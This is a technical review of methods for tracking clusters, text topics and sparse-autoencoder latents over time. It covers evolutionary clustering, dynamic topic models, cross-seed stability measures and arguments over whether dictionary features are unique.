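Clustering algorithms can give different answers on nearly identical data, and those with random steps can do so on exactly the same data. Chakrabarti, Kumar and Tomkins (2006), in *Evolutionary clustering*, proposed discouraging such jumps during the clustering itself. Each clustering should fit the current data well, but should also stay close to the previous one. In a patent application, Chakrabarti, Ravikumar and Tomkins (2007) call the penalties for failing at these aims the snapshot cost and the history cost. With a weight $\lambda$ on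 the second, the algorithm minimises

$$\text{snapshot cost}+\lambda\cdot\text{history cost}.$$

They built versions for two common clustering algorithms, and *On Evolutionary Spectral Clustering* (2009) extended the idea to another.

Smoothing a cluster's centre over time can make a sudden, permanent change look gradual. Suppose the centre is 0 at one step, and the average of the cluster's items then jumps to 1 and stays there. If the penalties for departing from the current average and from the previous centre are both squared distances, the new centre $c$ minimises $(c-1)^2+\lambda(c-c_{prev})^2$. With $\lambda=1$, the centre moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The same smoothing would halve a random blip, which is its purpose.

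Cazabet and Rossetti classify trackers by how much they smooth groupings over time. Some trackers find the best groups at each step and match them afterwards, as Greene and colleagues do. Others let past groupings influence the present one, or fit a single solution to the whole period. These three approaches closely resemble, respectively, matching, warm starts and joint training for dictionaries, although a warm start carries the past only in its starting weights and has no penalty for departing from earlier groupings. Cazabet and Rossetti consider none of the three best overall. Separate clusterings fit each moment best. A single solution is the most coherent over a long period but needs all the data in advance. Letting the past influence the present suits continuous monitoring, but the solution can degrade as each step builds on the last.

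### How well the trackers work

Greene and colleagues tested their method on artificial networks of 15,000 people with known groups, moving some people at each of ten steps. When 30% or more moved between steps, a threshold of 0.5 did worse than ignoring time and pooling all the links, while a threshold of 0.1 recovered the groups almost perfectly. This is because a group of constant size that replaces a fraction $x$ of its members has a Jaccard score of $(1-x)/(1+x)$ with its former self. The score falls below 0.5 once $x$ passes one third, but below 0.1 only once $x$ passes about 82%. Low thresholds were not always best, and higher ones also worked well in networks where each person belonged to several groups and the groups changed little.

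Real data rarely come with a correct answer. In their 2019 review, Cazabet and Rossetti wrote that the performance of most methods was largely unknown on real networks other than those they were designed for. Failla and colleagues later compared several sets of rules on records of face-to-face contact. In one case from a primary school, three groups came together, and newcomers made up half of the resulting group. Under Greene's rule, two groups merged and the third died. A stricter rule by Asur and colleagues assigned no event. The graded method gave equal weights of 0.45 to a merger and to an expansion, its term for a merger with many newcomers. Researchers can now run all three in the software documented in CDlib's *Community Events and LifeCycle*.

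The comparison had no ground truth, so it cannot show which description was right. It did show that the stability of the groups matters more than the choice of rule. Daily groups in the school largely matched its classes and had an average continuation weight of 0.78. In a hospital the average was 0.14, and most of the events that Greene's rule identified were complex mixtures of splits and merges. Failla and colleagues conclude that identifying events among such unstable groups seems "doomed to fail" under any framework.

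Some of that instability may come from the clustering algorithm. In the phone data, 86% of subscribers remained from one period to the next, but the groupings of consecutive periods had an agreement score of about 0.1, where 1 means identical. Regrouping a single period several times would show how far the score falls even when the data doesn't change. Greene and colleagues describe a related method by Rosvall and Bergstrom, who randomly perturb the network at each step and regroup it many times to see which groups are significant.

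### Tokens in place of people

All these methods assume that the items keep their identity over time. A phone number or an author's name, for example, identifies a person who was in both groups. The measurements used to form the groups, however, can change completely. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that MONIC still works when new words appear in a stream of documents, because it compares only the groups' members.

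For features, a fixed set of tokens can replace the people. The fiftieth token of a particular passage is the same item at every checkpoint, even if the network's activations on it have changed greatly. Each latent can then be represented by the set of tokens on which it fires, and the Jaccard overlap between these sets can link latents across checkpoints without comparing their directions. This method discards how strongly a latent fires on each token, which co-activation keeps.

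Many latents can fire on the same token, so a new latent can appear without taking tokens from an old one. If an old latent fires on the same 100 tokens at both checkpoints and a new latent fires on only 40 of them, their Jaccard scores with the old latent at the earlier checkpoint are 1 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, this counts as a split even though the old latent has not changed.

Chance overlap is also a bigger problem for latents. The non-overlapping groups in Greene's tests had 20 to 60 members out of 15,000, so two unrelated groups would share almost no members. Two unrelated latents that each fire on a random fraction $p$ of the tokens have an expected Jaccard score of about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.005 for latents that fire on 1% of tokens, but 0.11 at 20%, which is above the threshold that worked best in those tests, and one third at 50%. A single threshold for a whole dictionary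 would therefore link frequent latents too easily, unless the score subtracts the overlap expected by chance.

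## Following topics through a changing collection of documents

A topic model is used to find recurring themes in a large collection of texts. Topics are more like latents than groups of people are, because each topic is a learned vector. It assigns a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. In news about the 2004 Asian tsunami, for example, one topic's most probable words were "United", "Powell", "Bush" and "U.S.", followed closely by "relief" and "million". People read such lists and label the topics themselves, in this case as American aid.

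The standard model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). If document $d$ devotes a share $\theta_{dk}$ of its words to topic $k$, and topic $k$ gives word $w$ the probability $\phi_{kw}$, then the probability that a word in the document is $w$ is

$$p(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}.$$

A topic model represents a document as a weighted sum of topics, much as a dictionary represents an activation as a weighted sum of directions. The topics and the directions are both numbered arbitrarily. Researchers have tried to follow topics over time using joint training, warm starts and matching.

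### One model for all periods

Blei and Lafferty (2006), in *Dynamic Topic Models*, fit every period at once. Each topic $k$ has a score for every word in each period $t$, and these scores drift:

$$\beta_{t,k}\mid\beta_{t-1,k}\sim\mathcal N(\beta_{t-1,k},\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \phi_{t,k,w}=\frac{\exp(\beta_{t,k,w})}{\sum_v \exp(\beta_{t,k,v})}.$$

The first formula adds independent random noise of typical size $\sigma$ to each of last period's scores. The second turns the new scores into probabilities. With $\sigma=0.1$, one step typically raises or lowers a word's weight by about 10% before normalization. The accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps a typical change is a factor of about 2.7.

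Blei and Lafferty applied a 20-topic model to 30,000 articles from the journal *Science*, 250 a year from 1881 to 1999. In 1881, the most probable word stems in one physics topic were force, energy, motion, differ, light, measure, magnet, direct, matter and result. By 2000, they were state, energy, electron, magnet, field, atom, system, two, quantum and physic. The model also predicted the following year's articles better than two ordinary topic models, one trained on all previous years and the other on only the most recent year.

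Every topic in this model has exactly one predecessor and one successor, because the number of topics $K$ never changes. Topic 7 in 1950 comes from topic 7 in 1949 and leads to topic 7 in 1951. A subject can seem to appear when its share of the articles rises from almost nothing, but the model still gives it a word distribution for all the years before. Splits are just as hard to represent, because the second branch needs its own topic number from the start. Before the split, that topic must either duplicate the first branch or describe something unrelated. Blei and Lafferty thought the most promising extension of their work was a model of how topics appear and disappear.

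The shared number is also weak evidence that a topic has persisted. The equation includes the assumption that each period's topic 7 develops from the previous period's topic 7, so the fitted path between them would be smooth even if the subject had changed.

### Starting each period from the last

Rieger, Jentsch and Rahnenführer (2021) point out in *RollingLDA* that adding new documents to a joint model means fitting the whole model again, which may change the results for earlier years. Online LDA, which Hoffman and colleagues introduced in 2010, updates the topics one batch of documents at a time, but the batches have a fixed size and do not follow dates.

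RollingLDA first fits LDA to an initial stretch of text, which assigns every word in every document to a topic. For each new time period, it keeps the assignments from a recent window of documents, gives each word in the new documents a random topic, and runs the fitting procedure from there. Old assignments stay fixed in the final model, so a published time series doesn't change.

The retained assignments act as a prior for the new period, and a longer window makes that prior stronger. If a health topic carries over 900 word assignments, 90 of them to "virus", and new articles add 100 more, 50 of them to "virus", the word's share rises from 10% to 14% (140/1,000). With a shorter window that retains only 100 assignments, 10 of them to "virus", the same articles would raise the share to 30% (60/200). Lengthening the window therefore keeps topics more consistent but makes them slower to follow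 the news.

Rieger, Jentsch and Rahnenführer ran the method on about four million *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2020. In one model, they compared the health topic with itself from quarter to quarter using the cosine similarity of its word counts. The topic was stable over the long term, with a few sudden drops, including one when Covid broke out in early 2020. Since $K$ is fixed here too, the model has to fit a new subject such as Covid into an existing topic, which keeps its number while much of its content changes.

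They chose the cosine after testing six similarity measures on artificial word counts. It was the only one that did not register ordinary sampling noise as change. However, it depends heavily on a topic's most frequent words. Setting the counts of the top ten words to zero lowered the cosine to about 0.25, while multiplying the same counts left it close to 1.

### Linking separate models

In *Discovering Evolutionary Theme Patterns from Text*, Mei and Zhai (2005) fitted a separate model to each period and matched topics between periods. They scored each pair by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Stephens used for relabelling. Here it is the sum of $p\log(p/q)$ over all words, where $p$ is a word's probability in the later topic and $q$ in the earlier one.

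They linked topics wherever this distance was small enough. The result is an event graph with splits and merges, like those for social groups. TextFlow, a visualization tool from 2011, draws such histories as streams that divide and join.

Mei and Zhai collected 7,468 news articles about the tsunami, divided them into five overlapping periods of about two weeks, and extracted six topics from each. They report that, between the last two periods, a topic about rebels and peace talks split into one about the Aceh peace talks and one about North Korea. They also report that two topics about criticism of spending and policy in Iraq merged into one about the budget for Iraq and Afghanistan.

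The word lists make the split less convincing. The Aceh branch has almost the same top words as its parent, including "talks", "Aceh", "peace" and "rebels". The other branch begins with "Jones", "Palu", "station", "Pierson" and "song", with "North" and "Korea" appearing only after these. This looks more like one topic that continued and a poorly defined topic that happened to pass the threshold than like a true split.

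The direction of the divergence also affects which events the graph shows. Suppose a broad topic gives four words a probability of 1/4 each, and a narrow topic gives two of those words 1/2 each. If the broad topic is earlier, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the narrow topic is earlier, the divergence is infinite, because the broad topic uses two words that the narrow one gives zero probability. Real topics rarely have exact zeros, but the asymmetry remains, so this measure finds splits more easily than merges. *Complex temporal topic evolution modelling* shows a real case in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence revealed a split that the Bhattacharyya distance, a symmetric measure, missed.

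Graphs with many links raise another difficulty, which Mei and Zhai call thread ambiguity. Three topics from the first period of tsunami news resembled the same topic in the second. Mei and Zhai chose by hand which of the three belonged to the story they were following, and left an automatic method to future work.

### Topics that change when the text does not

LDA is usually fitted by random sampling, and separate runs on the same text can produce different topics. In *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020) measured this variation by fitting a 50-topic model 10,000 times to 7,657 *USA Today* articles from June to November 2016.

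To compare runs, they pooled the topics and grouped those with similar important words. Perfect agreement would give 50 groups, each with one topic from every run, and a score of 1. With two runs, each unmatched topic lowers the score by 0.01, so the score is 0.80 if ten of the 50 topics in each run have no match in the other.

On average, a run's similarity to the others in its set of 100 was between 0.796 and 0.877. If the whole shortfall from 1 comes from topics with no match in the other run, about six to ten topics per run are unmatched. With this noise floor, up to a fifth of the topics could change between a June model and a July model even if the news did not.

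Some topics were much more stable than others. When Rieger, Koppers and colleagues compared four runs closely, topics on the Trump–Clinton campaign and the Olympic medals appeared in all four. One run, which they had picked from among the least typical, had topics on video games and terrorism with no close counterpart in the other runs. They recommend fitting at least 50 models and keeping the one most similar to the rest. Models chosen this way had average similarities to one another of 0.862 to 0.895, so the procedure reduces the variation between runs but does not remove it.

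Splits can also appear between runs. In *How Many Topics?*, Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014) used matrix factorization, another way of finding topics, on eight collections of documents. For each number of topics, they fitted 100 models and used the Hungarian method to match each model's topics to those of a reference model. In *New York Times* articles from 1999, sports "often but not always" became two topics, baseball and basketball. If the model for one month happened to have one sports topic and the model for the next had two, a linked graph would show a split even if the newspaper's sports coverage had not changed. Each run used both a random 80% of the documents and a random start, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the differences between runs.

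Recent evaluations find that instability varies widely. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard clustering-based topic models often score only about 0.72 for agreement between runs, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) found consistently high stability across random starts, even with more than 25 topics.

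The effect of the number of topics on stability depends on what is compared. *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models* (2020) found that models with more topics tend to be less stable. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) compared how LDA models arrange a set of items relative to one another, and found that the random seed mattered more with 5 topics than with 200. These findings are compatible because two models can have different topics and still organise the documents in the same way, although that similarity is little help in tracking individual topics.

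Agreement between runs does not show that the topics are right, either. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated 50 artificial collections from ten known topics and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. The exception was a set of topics that shared no words, for which LDA recovered the top ten words almost perfectly, but not the full distributions. So a topic that appears in every run could still be wrong, for example because it blends two real subjects.

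### The chain problem

A chain of topics can drift as a social group does when it gradually replaces its members, and cosines show how far a few strong links allow it to go. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are about 25.8 degrees apart. If every step turns the vector by that angle in the same direction, three steps turn it by 77.5 degrees, and the cosine between the first and last vectors is 0.22. A fourth step takes it past a right angle, to −0.23. In general, if every link has a cosine of at least $c$, the ends of a chain of $n$ links are only guaranteed a cosine of

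$$\cos(n\arccos c),$$

for as long as the total angle stays below 180 degrees. After that there is no guarantee at all.

Word counts cannot be negative, so the cosine between two topics never falls below 0. It can reach 0, however. Imagine a topic about broadcasting in which only two words matter, "radio" and "television":

| Period | "radio" | "television" | Cosine with previous period | Cosine with first period |
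|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 44 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 62 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 22 | 98 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Each topic in the chain closely matches the next, but the first and last share no words. Decoder directions can have negative coordinates, so the last latent in a chain can even point the opposite way from the first. The usual threshold for matching latents is also lower. At a cosine of 0.7, two links are enough for the first and last latents to have a cosine of −0.02.

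This worst case occurs only when every step turns in the same direction. If each step instead turns at right angles to all the earlier turns, the cosine between the ends is $c^n$. With links at 0.9, that is 0.73 after three links and 0.35 after ten. Random noise in a space with hundreds of dimensions behaves roughly like this. The changes can also cancel out, as when a topic moves away during an election and returns afterwards. The link scores are the same in all these cases, so finding out which one occurred requires comparing the ends directly.

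The physics topic from *Science* is a real example of such a chain. Blei and Lafferty list its top ten words at 13 dates, about a decade apart. Each list shares at least six words with the next, but the first and last lists, for 1881 and 2000, share only "energy" and "magnet". Most readers would still call it one subject whose vocabulary changed as physics changed.

In abstracts from a data-mining conference, Mei and Zhai found a chain of themes that is harder to describe as one subject. It ran from classification in 1999, through statistical analysis and decision making, to text classification in 2002, and then to the Web and social networks in 2003. They present these links as one theme evolving into another, which is a weaker claim than saying the theme stayed the same.

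Word overlap alone cannot show whether a topic's subject has changed or only its vocabulary. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) argues that a topic's vocabulary can change greatly while its subject continues, and tests whether language models can judge continuity better. The language models' judgments worked well for topics from one dynamic topic model but inconsistently for topics from another.

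If the links in a chain are well above the noise floor, they show that the topic changed gradually and which earlier topic it descended from. A direct comparison of 1881 with 2000 would miss this history. But the chain does not show that a label written for the first topic still fits the last.

The strength of a link also depends partly on how often researchers fit the topics. If a topic turns steadily through 90 degrees, the cosine between consecutive fits is 0.988 when the turn is divided into ten equal steps and 0.9999 when it is divided into a hundred. The first and last versions of the topic are 90 degrees apart in both cases, so a link score means little without the interval between fits.

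Fitting topics more often also gives a matching method more chances to make an error. If each link has a 95% chance of joining the right topics and the errors are independent, a chain of ten links has a 60% chance of containing no error, and a chain of a hundred has a 0.6% chance. One wrong link can make the rest of the chain follow a different topic, and every later link may still look strong.

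## Retraining the dictionary on an unchanged network

Training a second dictionary on an unchanged network shows how much dictionaries differ from one training run to the next. Evidence that the network changed has to exceed that difference. The second dictionary needs a new seed, because with the same seed and the same data in the same order, the second run would repeat the first and the difference would appear to be zero. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think that another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers probably depended on this shared seed. A shared seed could also make the dictionaries of two checkpoints look more alike.

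### Two seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. The dictionaries saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched latents between dictionaries with the Hungarian method, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and 42% of latents met this test. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

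Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same share, so the one-to-one matching does not explain the low figures. Some of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions, so a single run misses interpretable features that another run finds.

With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other dictionary. This fraction fell as seeds were added, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. In TopK dictionaries, the shared fraction rose with longer training but fell with more latents or a larger $k$. On GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries, which use the standard firing penalty, agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries did.

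### How often a latent reappears

A percentage for the whole dictionary does not show which latents to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimated a reappearance probability for each latent. They trained their 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, with a billion tokens each and the same order of data. For latent $i$ in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

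$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\,\langle d_i,d^{(r)}_j\rangle\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The probabilities average about 0.75, but their distribution has two peaks, one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Depending on the experiment, 45% to 52% of latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable, leaving a large group in between.

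These probabilities show how often each latent would go missing by chance. Suppose a latent has a reappearance probability of 0.97 at step 1,000 and is missing from a dictionary trained at step 2,000. If the network had not changed, this would happen 3% of the time. The absence is fair evidence of a change if the latent was chosen in advance, but among 8,000 such latents, about 240 would go missing by chance. Training three dictionaries at step 2,000 and requiring the latent to be missing from all of them would reduce the expected number of false disappearances to less than one, if the runs are independent. For a latent with a probability of 0.3, a single disappearance is almost no evidence of a change, because it would happen 70% of the time on an unchanged network.

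A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Cosines between random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036, so 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above the mean. The highest cosine between a given direction and 16,384 random ones would typically be only about 0.14. Real decoder directions are not random, but *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that the mean absolute cosine between latents within its ordinary dictionaries for Pythia-70M was between 0.035 and 0.043, close to the 0.035 for random directions in the same space.

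Two latents can match far better than chance and still differ, since directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart. The 0.7 threshold comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues added latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. Latents whose highest cosine with any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, which suggests that they added something new. Those above 0.7 tended to make it worse by representing the same thing twice. The paper sets the threshold at 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so 0.7 does not apply to every model. Two latents with similar directions may also do different things in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests for this by removing each latent of a pair.

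### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction and measured the damage. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents barely changed reconstruction quality, and GPT-2's next-token predictions became only slightly worse when they fed the result back into the model. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

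Stable and unstable latents also had different descriptions. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. One unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", and one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

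A study of checkpoints could therefore exclude the unstable latents and keep most of what the dictionary reconstructs. However, the masking test measures average damage, and a latent that fires on one token in a thousand can hardly affect an average, even if it matters a great deal on that token. Someone looking for a rare dangerous behaviour may care about these latents in particular.

### The same plane, different axes

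A latent can fail to reappear because the second dictionary doesn't cover the same part of activation space, or because it represents that part with different directions. The second case is easiest to see in two dimensions.

Suppose part of the network's activation can be any point on a plane, with every direction equally common. One dictionary has four latents pointing north, east, south and west, and another has four pointing northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. Either dictionary can reconstruct any point exactly with at most two active latents, and both fire equally strongly on average. They therefore have the same loss, so the random seed determines which directions the latents take, although every run recovers the same plane.

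In two dimensions, north and northeast have a cosine of 0.71, which just passes the 0.7 threshold. The disagreement grows with the number of dimensions. In four dimensions, each axis in the second set can lie at the same angle to all four axes in the first, so no cosine exceeds 0.5. By the 0.7 threshold, the two dictionaries would then share no latents, although they cover the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that unstable latents from different dictionaries lie in a shared region. The main directions of variation among one dictionary's unstable latents accounted for another dictionary's unstable latents almost as well as that dictionary's own main directions did. The shared region is fairly large, though. By a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively fills, the unstable latents fill roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about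 620 for an equal number of stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Dictionaries with different seeds found the other 80 features almost perfectly every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, though they caution that it may not account for all the unstable latents in real networks.

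Even when individual latents change, a researcher can sometimes still track the region that a group of them spans. If that span stays the same from one checkpoint to the next, the likely explanation for the changed latents is a new choice of axes.

### The floor moves

How much the dictionaries disagree depends heavily on their type. This table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for layer 7 of GPT-2, using dictionaries with 16,384 latents, about 60 of which fire per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK is trained to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

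| Dictionary | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with firing penalty | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The share of unstable latents also varies by layer. In TopK dictionaries of this size, it was 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3.1% at layer 10. Quadrupling the number of latents lowered the share at layer 4 to 8.8%, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A floor taken from another paper could easily be several times too high or too low.

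More training data helps up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable fraction fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With BatchTopK, which applies the limit on firing to a whole batch of tokens, 2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's rule after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents have settled. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their starting weights, in which case dictionaries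 trained from independent seeds might agree even less.

The state of the network also affects the floor. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, most latents were unstable across a wide range of thresholds. Automatic descriptions of these latents could still score highly, so a high-scoring description doesn't show that the network learned anything. An early checkpoint is closer to a random network than a late one is, so its floor is probably higher. Researchers who measure the floor only at the end of training may therefore mistake instability in the early dictionaries for rapid change in the network. Measuring the floor at both checkpoints being compared is safer.

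### Is there a true dictionary to find?

Ghosh and colleagues list four conditions under which two dictionaries must agree as the amount of data grows. The dictionaries must have the same objective, the loss on the sample must approach the loss on all possible data, training must find the lowest loss, and only one dictionary, ignoring how its features are numbered, may achieve that loss. The first two are easy to arrange. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training, which can stop at many different local optima instead of finding the lowest loss. In the map example, more than one dictionary achieves the lowest loss, so better training would not make the dictionaries agree.

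Older mathematics shows that a unique answer is at least possible. Song and colleagues apply a result that depends on the spark condition, which a dictionary $D$ meets at sparsity $k$ if no activation has two different descriptions with at most $k$ latents each:

$$Dh=Dh' \;\Rightarrow\; h=h'\qquad\text{whenever } h \text{ and } h' \text{ have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

Two dictionaries of $m$ latents that meet this condition must be the same up to order and scale if both exactly reproduce a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ activations, using at most $k$ latents per activation. For 16 latents with 3 active, the formula gives 940,800 activations. Song and colleagues needed only 50,000 in an artificial test of that size, where TopK dictionaries recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the formula gives about $10^{363}$. Real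 dictionaries also do not reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem explains how dictionaries could agree but does not predict that they will.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network builds every activation from at most $K$ "atoms" out of a fixed stock of $M$ directions, and that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with enough variety in their strengths. They prove that any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must then use more than $K$ latents for some activations. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it must use at least $2K$ for some activations.

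No one knows $M$, and real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every atom. A second theorem covers this case. If the sparsity is right, a small dictionary trained to a low enough loss approximately recovers the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries recover more of them. Peng and colleagues tested what follows from this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors:

- About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents.
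- Between 26% and 59% of latents matched between dictionaries trained on different collections of text. For principal components, an older way of finding directions, the median was 1%.
- Broad features that disappeared as dictionaries grew sometimes came back. The best latent for words beginning with "a" got worse at intermediate sizes, when latents for "ab" and "ap" took over, and recovered at the largest.

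Leask and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down further), and they argue that dictionaries are neither complete nor atomic. A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but the closest latents in a 768-latent dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of a large one. The second dictionary split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people and German. It explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is partial.

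Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape with two firing at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to fire, so the penalty favours the nine.

The two sides disagree about what this example shows. Peng and colleagues would say that the dictionary is too small or too sparse, and that "blue square" is a molecule that would separate into atoms in a larger dictionary that allowed more latents to fire. Their results offer some support, since the dip for words beginning with "a" vanished when they let more latents fire in the smaller dictionaries. Their uniqueness theorem also excludes the nine-latent solution, but only if colour and shape vary in strength independently. A "blue square" direction cannot reproduce an activation with twice as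 much blue as square. If the two strengths always rise and fall together, the direction can reproduce every blue-square activation, and the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem also doesn't cover the map example, because Peng and colleagues assume that no small set of directions can cancel out the way north and south do. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* likewise treats pairs of opposite directions as an obstacle to a unique solution. The theory therefore excludes by assumption the structure that Gerasimov and colleagues propose for unstable latents. Peng and colleagues suggest, with examples but no proof, that apparently multidimensional structures, such as a space of colours, can arise from ordinary atoms that tend to fire together.

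Their tests varied dictionary size and data but not the seed, and used embeddings rather than activations inside a text-generating model. The theory also contains an unspecified constant, so it does not predict what share of latents should persist, and a result of 40% would not have refuted it. The evidence so far best supports the view that a set of common features is reproducible, while rarer latents depend on dictionary size, sparsity and seed. This would also explain why Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries, even though most latents in a small dictionary reappear in a large one.

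### Raising agreement, and the price

Song and colleagues think low agreement comes largely from poor training choices. They measure agreement as the average absolute cosine after the best one-to-one matching, and reached 0.80 with TopK on Pythia-160M. They found TopK among the most consistent types and the standard ReLU dictionary less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues tuned each type for agreement, and their average includes latents that hardly ever fire, of which the standard dictionary had many. Either could explain the difference.

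The difference between an average cosine of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 42% is also smaller than it looks. If half the latents matched perfectly and the other half had cosines of 0.6, the average would be 0.80 with only half above the threshold. Agreement rose steeply with firing frequency, from 0.51 for latents that fire at most 2.4 times per million tokens to 0.96 for the most common ones.

Another approach is to give the latents a natural order. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains a dictionary to reconstruct activations from only its first few latents, with a varying cutoff, so that the most useful ones move to the front. The paper proves that this removes the arbitrary numbering if the underlying dictionary is unique and its features differ in frequency. On Gemma 2 2B, the order became more consistent between seeds,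 and the earliest latents agreed better. The method did less to make different seeds learn the same latents. Averaged over the whole dictionary, agreement was lower than for Matryoshka dictionaries, which order latents only in groups, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights when training dictionaries on Pythia-70M, and the fraction of live latents shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left about 90% of the latents dead, with 1,699 of 16,384 still live in the dictionary they examined most closely. In absolute numbers, shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Adding a latent's direction also visibly steered the model's text towards the described concept more often, in 13.0% of attempts compared with 6.3% without the penalty. The 13.0% excludes 115 of 300 sampled latents for which the penalized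 dictionary yielded no valid description, and counting those as failures lowers it to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the dictionary being smaller, but they did not check this by training a small one without the penalty.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of these drawbacks by pooling the latents of several dictionaries. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. Its scores on other tests were similar, some slightly higher and some slightly lower. The method requires training several dictionaries for every checkpoint. Some of the selected latents also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction.

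### Agreement is not truth

Agreement between runs can prove little, because even perfect agreement can come entirely from the method. For example, computing principal components involves no random start, so the same data gives the same directions every time. But Peng and colleagues found that these directions had almost no counterparts when the text changed.

Low agreement between dictionaries does not prove that a dictionary is wrong. In an artificial test by Song and colleagues, dictionaries with 160 latents for 80 true features matched those features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run could represent the same feature in a different acceptable way.

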